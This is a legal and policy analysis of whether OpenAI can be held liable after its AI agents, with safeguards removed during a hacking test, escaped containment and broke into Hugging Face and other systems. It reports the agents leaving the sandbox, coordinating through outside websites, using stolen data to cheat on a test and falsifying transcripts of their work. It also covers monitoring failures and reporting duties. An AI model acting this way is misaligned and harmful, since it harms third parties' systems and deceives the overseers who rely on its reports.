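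Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, where removing the brakes does not make the crash a crime. The comparison is fair for switching off the filters, since OpenAI couldn't have measured the models' full ability with them on. But a crash test takes place on a closed track, and by 7 July OpenAI had found a serious breach in the barrier around its own test. It repaired the damage it knew about before restarting, which counts against recklessness, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for new ways out. Some of its staff had seen them get out before.

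A jury might well call this reckless, but under § 1030(a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. The offence covers someone who deliberately enters a hospital's network and recklessly crashes it, but not someone who recklessly releases a program that then enters the network by itself.

Cohen and her colleagues cite two decisions, but neither fills this gap. One is the Morris ruling. In the other, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim go ahead against a carmaker whose remote software update had damaged a vehicle's system. Both defendants intended the access, though not the damage. Porsche meant to send the update, and Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines.

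Prosecutors would also have to prove damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines, and the agents altered one of its private code collections. But *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. Prosecutors could probably still prove damage, but proving intent would be the main obstacle.

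### Whether repetition changes what a company knows

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance, because after a second, third or fourth incident, a company knows what its agents can do. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

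In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

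An incident that OpenAI discovered in August, while going through old records, can't show what its staff knew in early July, so it can count against the company only in a later case. The signs that staff noticed in May and June are much better evidence about Hugging Face, although different teams noticed them. In a 1987 bank case, a federal appeals court let jurors combine what several employees knew to decide what the company knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' knowledge to establish intention, which the CFAA requires.

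Repetition also makes it harder to say what a company "knows." Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so Anthropic could truthfully say of any single run that it did not expect a break-in. But if it repeated all the runs under the same conditions, it should expect several more. It is unclear whether that amounts to knowing that it will break into someone's computer. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but the law does not treat it as a murderer, partly because it doesn't know which cars will do so and doesn't want any deaths. The carmaker also sells something useful that it cannot make perfectly safe. A company that left a known internet connection open for a second round of hacking tests would have a much weaker excuse, and at some point a jury could infer that it had accepted the break-ins as part of the work.

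The table applies this reasoning to what investigators might find out about OpenAI's staff.

| Possible finding | Could prosecutors bring an access charge? |
|---|---|
| Someone told the agents to enter outside systems without permission | Yes |
| Someone saw the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue | Arguably, for what happened afterwards |
| Someone thought an escape was likely but hoped it would not happen | Probably not, because this is recklessness about access |
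| Nobody considered the possibility | No |

OpenAI's published account fits the last two rows. A single message from 11 or 12 July showing that an employee had noticed the attack could move the case into the second row.

### The charging policy and the executive order

The Justice Department's policy makes a charge even harder to bring, because it requires the defendant to have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were in Hugging Face's systems, the case would not meet that requirement.

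OpenAI might also appeal to the policy's protection for good-faith security research, since it ran the test partly to decide what safeguards its models needed. I expect that argument to fail, because the agents entered Hugging Face to look for clues about a test, not to find and report flaws. The policy treats a novel kind of offence as a reason to prosecute, and this one was novel. But that factor helps prosecutors choose between cases they can prove, so it cannot make up for a lack of intent.

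On 2 June 2026, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order specifically includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, if the data is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

The order can make prosecutors more likely to bring a case, but only Congress can create a federal crime, and the order refers to access that is already illegal. Cohen and her colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they say they think that the order and the July incidents together may expose companies to criminal liability that did not exist a few months earlier. Voss reads the order as aimed at people who deliberately use agents for hacking, which seems right. OpenAI's agents used the Hugging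 Face data only to cheat on a test.

### A gap in the law or a choice

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Reuters reported that the FBI had been told, according to Forlini, and the FBI declined to comment. No federal agency has publicly confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but one may exist, since investigators usually keep quiet until there are charges.

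Congress has been more visible. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". He sent the company 16 questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined an invitation to the hearing at which Ohm spoke, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Senators cannot bring charges, but OpenAI's answers could matter to a prosecutor.

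On the public evidence, the statute explains the lack of charges against OpenAI better than favouritism does. Prosecutors could have charged Uber under existing law in 2022 and chose not to, but with OpenAI they would have to persuade a court to accept a new theory of intent. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. There would be little need for the bill if the CFAA clearly made them liable already.

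Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. But Congress could make it a crime to recklessly release any program, whether a worm or an AI agent, that breaks into other people's computers.

The conclusion that nobody intended the break-in depends heavily on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew. Wijk and colleagues could not check that account, because their terms covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also ask for changes to their report, though Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings. Prosecutors can choose to demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and the gap in the statute is no reason for them not to find out which row of the table applies.

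Even a provable case might not end in a conviction, because the department's March 2026 policy favours companies that come forward. OpenAI identified itself publicly, published a detailed report and helped Hugging Face investigate. Its disclosure might not count as voluntary, because Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities, but the company might still be offered a non-prosecution agreement. A new offence would therefore allow a penalty but not make one likely.

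The federal government also has a civil option that does not require intent. Some people Johnson interviewed suggested that the FTC could treat break-ins by agents as an unfair practice under Section 5. Hugging Face's customers could not have prevented the attack, which would help the FTC's case. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the agents read very little customer data. As a first offender, OpenAI would probably face an order and no fine.

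### Hugging Face's position

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he thanked the company for its collaboration. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence.

Delangue's view deserves some weight because his company knows more about the attack than almost anyone outside OpenAI. But the CFAA doesn't require malice. He also has business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, and the incident suits his long-standing argument that companies should develop AI safety in the open.

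Weil notes that a lawsuit would not face the usual practical obstacles. OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible, published its decision to weaken the safeguards and has plenty of money. Hugging Face could easily show the $5,000 in losses the CFAA requires, because it had to rebuild machines and hire outside experts. But it would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access, and the statute bars claims over negligently designed software. A negligence claim under state law looks more promising.

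Hugging Face could still change its mind and bring a CFAA claim until July 2028. Prosecutors and states can act without its permission. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

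## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

State officials began gathering evidence about the Hugging Face attack well before California sued. In August 2026 a group of Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and Alabama served the company with a subpoena. A company that deletes files after receiving a preservation demand can face penalties in a later case, even though the demand is not an accusation. A subpoena requires the company to hand over documents.

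Both tools suit this case, because the biggest unknown is what OpenAI's staff knew while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A private group went to court before any state did.

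### A hacking claim under California law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

That law, section 502 of the Penal Code, resembles the CFAA but is broader in some ways. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or copies data without permission, even if they were allowed to use the computer. It also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer. This wording fits better than the CFAA's when a company's software breaks into a computer. Victims can sue without showing $5,000 of losses.

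The main obstacle under section 502 is the word "knowingly". In California criminal law it means being aware of the relevant facts, even if the person doesn't realise that the act is illegal. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet in May, which helps LASST. But knowing that agents have got out of a test doesn't mean knowing that they are inside somebody else's computers. On the public evidence, a claim under section 502 therefore faces much the same difficulty as one under the federal statute.

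### Whether OpenAI can blame its agents

California has a newer rule that might help. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bonta took the same position at his press conference in November, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

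Under the rule, a company can still contest liability for its AI's actions by arguing that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

It is less clear whether the rule helps a plaintiff prove knowledge. OpenAI could argue that it did not know about the break-in because the agents chose the target themselves. LASST could reply that this is the forbidden defence in different words. OpenAI could answer that the plaintiff has to prove knowledge, so denying it is not a defence. OpenAI has the better argument on the wording, since the legislature barred a defence and left the elements of section 502 unchanged. But the rule is less than a year old, and judges have little precedent to follow.

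Section 1714.46 would be more useful in a negligence case. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for running a careless test, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by pointing out that the agents had made their own decisions. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI was careless and that this led to the break-in.

### Whether an advocacy group can sue

LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 allows the owner or lessee of a computer or data to sue if they suffer a loss. Hugging Face fits that description, but LASST, as an advocacy group, does not.

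The Unfair Competition Law offers another way to sue, because it also covers violations of other statutes. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the violation.

An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent its own resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association pursue a claim against an insurer because the association's staff had spent time helping doctors deal with the insurer's policy. The work must respond to the practice itself, and preparing the lawsuit does not count. LASST would therefore need evidence that it diverted staff from other projects to deal with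 OpenAI's conduct. That is harder to show for an organisation that specialises in legal action than for one that advises doctors.

If a court dismisses the suit for lack of standing, it will not decide whether OpenAI violated section 502. The attorney general does not have this problem, because Proposition 64 still lets public enforcers sue when they have suffered no loss themselves.

### California's complaint

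Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny, citing the BBC, reported that this appeared to be the first lawsuit by a state over the attack, and had found no ruling as of 17 November. Courts often take months to decide whether such claims can go ahead, so for now the state's case consists of allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the business. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or firms later. The state has not named any executive so far.

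The state's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, removed their safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Much of this matches what OpenAI has published about the weeks before the attack, so the two sides will probably argue less about what happened than about whether OpenAI broke the law.

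The complaint and OpenAI's technical report appear to differ on how the company discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report describes an alert on OpenAI's own network that led staff to the agents, after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring does not appear to have worked well in either account, but the difference could matter to a claim about how closely the company watched its tests.

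The complaint also describes the attack as part of a longer series. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc lists some of the other targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state alleges that agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses in some cases, and that in another they gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys.

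OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had identified were low-severity, with little or no impact. Both sides could be right, because a loss-of-control incident is any event in which an agent acts outside its developer's limits. The term could cover both a break-in and a brief, harmless visit to a public website. The number shows that the Hugging Face attack was not the only such incident, but not how many of the others were dangerous.

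### Why the state alleged deception

Neither of California's two main claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. One is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape, but that it failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

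To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI made statements likely to mislead the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead, or that any particular customer relied on the statements or lost money. The attack helps prove the claim by showing what the testing environment was really like, but the violation would be OpenAI's misleading statements.

OpenAI could respond that its assurances were too general to be true or false. "We take safety seriously" is harder to disprove than a promise that staff watch every test. The company could also argue that its statements were true when it made them. The state's strongest evidence would be a specific assurance that OpenAI made or left uncorrected after its staff had seen agents escape in May and June.

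OpenAI might also invoke the First Amendment, since companies have more freedom to join a public debate than to advertise a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court considered statements Nike made publicly to defend working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech because they were about Nike's own operations and could influence buyers. The state may punish commercial speech if it is misleading. OpenAI's descriptions of how it tests its models are similar to Nike's statements, but a general warning about the future of AI would be much less like an advertisement.

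### Why the state alleged a public nuisance

The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. California's Civil Code broadly defines a nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the state must connect it to the defendant's conduct.

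Nuisance law is well suited to continuing dangers because its main remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. Courts have treated explosives stored near houses as a nuisance before anything blew up. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's experiments, alleging in its complaint that they threaten any computer or network connected to the internet. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), the state fears that AI agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

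The harm so far looks small compared with the harm the state fears, which makes its case harder. The agents reached only five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, and nobody has reported that they shut down a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI can argue that a future attack by a different model is too speculative to be a nuisance. The state can answer that more than 80 incidents make another one likely, and that waiting for a serious one would defeat the purpose of abatement. How convincing that answer is will depend on what those incidents involved.

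Courts have ruled both ways on whether nuisance law covers the sale and promotion of harmful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies whose predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product. The case against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance, in which the defendant carries on a dangerous activity, than the paint and opioid cases were, because OpenAI was running its experimental models itself and they were not yet on sale.

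The nuisance claim would survive even if a court decided that OpenAI had never misled anyone, and the deception claim does not require a judge to extend an old doctrine to AI. Because both rest on general laws, federal attempts to override state laws written for AI are less likely to affect them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's records

Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. The company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and responsive with the attorney general's office.

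A company may lawfully object that a subpoena is too broad or covers confidential material, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September one. His allegation also differs from the case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, who hid a breach the FTC did not know about. Bonta knew there were more incidents and complains that OpenAI would not describe them. Still, if OpenAI handed over little beyond what it had already published, its claim to transparency is weak.

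The lawsuit gives California better ways to get the records. If the case survives OpenAI's first challenges, state lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. Evidence that someone at OpenAI noticed the attack in progress could strengthen the state's civil case and, if it became public, also help federal prosecutors.

### How large the penalty could be

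The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc. That is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, and a judge can set a lower amount after considering factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. A nuisance claim carries no such penalty, so the total depends on how many times OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law.

If each of 80 loss-of-control incidents counted as one violation, the most a court could impose would be

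80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant, or $400,000 for the two companies. A penalty of $1 billion would require 400,000 violations. The table applies the same maximum to other ways of counting. The last two rows use invented numbers of people.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
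| Each recorded action in the attack | About 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading statement | 400,000 | $1 billion |
| Each Californian who received a misleading statement | 4 million | $10 billion |

Counting agents or actions would be hard to justify, because the law penalises business practices and the number of commands a program sends is a poor measure of the company's wrongdoing. Counting people or statements is more realistic. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic implants, a judge found about 275,000 violations, mostly by counting the company's deceptive communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court cut the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales staff said in conversations with doctors.

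The 400,000 people needed for a $1 billion penalty are about 1% of California's population. OpenAI has far more users than that, but few may have read its descriptions of how it tests experimental models. An assurance in ChatGPT's sign-up process would produce many more violations than the same words in a technical report. The deception claim could therefore make the penalty thousands of times larger than a count of incidents would, even though the incidents made the case newsworthy.

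The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing directly from the test. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by misleading customers or saved on safeguards.

### What an injunction could change

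An injunction could hurt OpenAI more than the fines. If a judge barred the company from testing hacking models until it could contain and monitor them properly, the delay might put it behind its competitors. That would give OpenAI a strong reason to fix the problem even if the fines were trivial.

Such an order would be difficult to word. If it only told OpenAI to test models "safely", the company would not know what it had to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. California's courts do not have to follow that decision, but they would face the same problem. The order could instead require OpenAI to cut off all internet access during hacking tests, or to stop every test in which an agent escapes. Those terms would be easier to enforce, but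 they could become outdated as the models and tests change.

The penalties for disobeying an injunction would not be very large either. Under the Unfair Competition Law, an intentional violation carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a full year would cost at most about $2.2 million. OpenAI would probably worry more about the judge's power to hold it in contempt.

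### Whether California has singled out OpenAI

Pusateri objected that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, Boone reported. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Bot Mutiny, citing the BBC, reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed similar attacks by their models. The FTC has opened an investigation that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

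Four other plaintiffs, all advocacy groups, took the industry-wide approach on 12 November, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their counsel include a lawyer from LASST, and one of the groups, Public Citizen, compiled the counts of dropped federal cases. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists, among other incidents, two that news reports attributed to Anthropic's models: a false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's paywalled vote-count data. The groups are asking for an injunction and will also have to satisfy Proposition 64.

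However, the states have good reasons to start with OpenAI. Hundreds of its agents joined a single attack after its staff had seen agents escape, whereas the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July followed a misunderstanding about internet access. OpenAI is also accused of misleading the public and withholding records, which an industry-wide problem would not excuse.

The comparison is still incomplete because each company has mostly reported on itself. A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so suing the company that reports the most could discourage others from searching. California could reduce this risk by investigating OpenAI's rivals just as thoroughly and giving credit for prompt disclosure. Bonta's office said in September that it was still monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

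OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is unlikely to succeed as a legal defence. Enforcers cannot sue everyone at once, and a defendant generally has to show that the enforcer chose it for an improper reason, such as punishing it for its political views. OpenAI's objection would be stronger if the state found equally strong evidence against a competitor and did nothing.

OpenAI was also facing state lawsuits over its chatbot, ChatGPT. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging deception, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits that shared long identical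 passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Those cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so they will not decide whether a state can hold a developer responsible for a break-in by its agents.

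## The new AI laws and proposals, tested on the same incident

California's claims against OpenAI rest on general laws, although the state already had a statute for the largest AI developers. That statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act covers the same companies. All four laws require developers to report serious incidents, but it is doubtful whether any clearly required OpenAI to report this one.

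### The state reporting laws

Under SB 53, a developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

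New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law is called SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The definition covers four events:

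- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

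The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it could be reportable only if the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, doubted that the agents' conduct clearly qualified. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task. Later evidence that some agents falsified the transcripts of their work makes deception easier to prove. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI.

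The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to prove. An agent that can break into a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but reading five datasets is still far from killing 50 people. Arnold and Llerena concluded that a duty to report was "far from clear".

KQED went further, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which applies only if the test was designed to elicit the deception. But KQED was right that OpenAI had a respectable argument for not reporting the incident to the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but didn't think the work was finished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's tougher bill one year and signed SB 53 the next, after Wiener softened it.

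SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack exceeded that threshold. If it didn't, the state would have to rely on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved.

Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the incident, California would have learned little from the report. A developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. OpenAI's voluntary account in August contained far more than the law could have required.

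The maximum penalty is also low for companies of this size. If a developer expects an embarrassing report to cost it $20 million in lost business, a single $1 million penalty would not make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the state were certain to find out. The developer would need another reason to report, such as fear of a lawsuit for misleading the public.

Two other parts of SB 53 may be more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and faces the same penalty for not following it. California already alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If those policies were also in the published framework, the state could seek that penalty without showing that the attack was a critical safety incident. The law also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant dangers, according to the Governor of California (2025), so an employee who saw agents escaping in May might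 have had some protection in going to the state.

### The European reporting duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) shows that the company could have argued that it had no duty to.

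The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The definition fits poorly because legislators wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose and didn't change it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

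The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The guidelines mention cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so they arguably cover a model that attacks someone else. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, has a similar rule and gives developers five days to make a first report. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so under the code its first report would have been due by 25 July.

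Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. Herbosch favours the Commission's broad reading because reporting is meant to alert regulators to risks they can't see. That is a persuasive account of what legislators wanted, but a company facing a fine could reply that it is entitled to rely on the definition they passed.

OpenAI has already shown how much depends on the interpretation of the reporting duty. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A duty to report also can't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI did file a report after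 its agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered that incident, not OpenAI or the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, as well as report incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. The Commission could therefore pursue OpenAI for poor precautions even if the attack was not a reportable incident, and without proving that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

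Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require corrective measures. It can ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing an information request or blocking a test "is finable on its own", according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. That is a clear advantage over SB 53, under which the state must rely on its general powers to get details.

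Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported that the Commission was holding talks with both companies on 31 July. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and about outside testing and monitoring of how people use the models.

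*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test.

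The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside one, so this exclusion may not help the Commission, even though the agents ended up in real companies' systems.

The Commission takes a broader view, saying that a developer's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who regards the Act as product legislation built around putting things on the market. He thinks applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they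 keep in-house is outside the Act.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for one of OpenAI's models than for the other. OpenAI already intended to sell GPT-5.6 Sol while testing it, and released it on 9 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. The internal model was mainly responsible for the attack, but OpenAI said it never intended to release that model to the public. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement made the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part. If only the internal model had taken part, the Commission's case would be much weaker.

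Under a narrow reading, a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell could escape the rules, while a safer model on general sale would have to comply. That is a good reason for legislators to close the gap, though a court might decide that it can't close the gap itself.

Timing could also be a problem, because the power to fine developers began in August 2026, after the attack, although their duties have applied since August 2025. OpenAI can argue that the Commission has no power to fine it for what happened in July. That argument would not protect it if it gave misleading answers to the October requests or failed to fix its precautions afterwards.

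### The value of reporting near misses

An account written after 20 July could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack was over. The useful report would have been an earlier one about the warning signs, when agents were escaping but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. None of the laws clearly requires that. If they did, their present deadlines would have produced these dates:

| What OpenAI's staff noticed | New York, 72 hours | EU code for cyber breaches, 5 days | California, 15 days |
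|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About the start of June | Early June | By mid-June |
| 27 June: agents probing the internal network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: someone or something in control of the package service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 10 to 13 July. A report about the May incident would have arrived in time under any of the deadlines, but California's deadline would have been too slow for the July incident. This timing depends on OpenAI's staff recognising what they had seen, and the company says its leaders did not recognise it.

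Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. A company can more easily tell whether its agent reached the internet than whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. LawAI would also apply the duty to every model a frontier developer builds and let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony. That last power is essential, because an agency that could only file a report it received in June would not have prevented the attack either.

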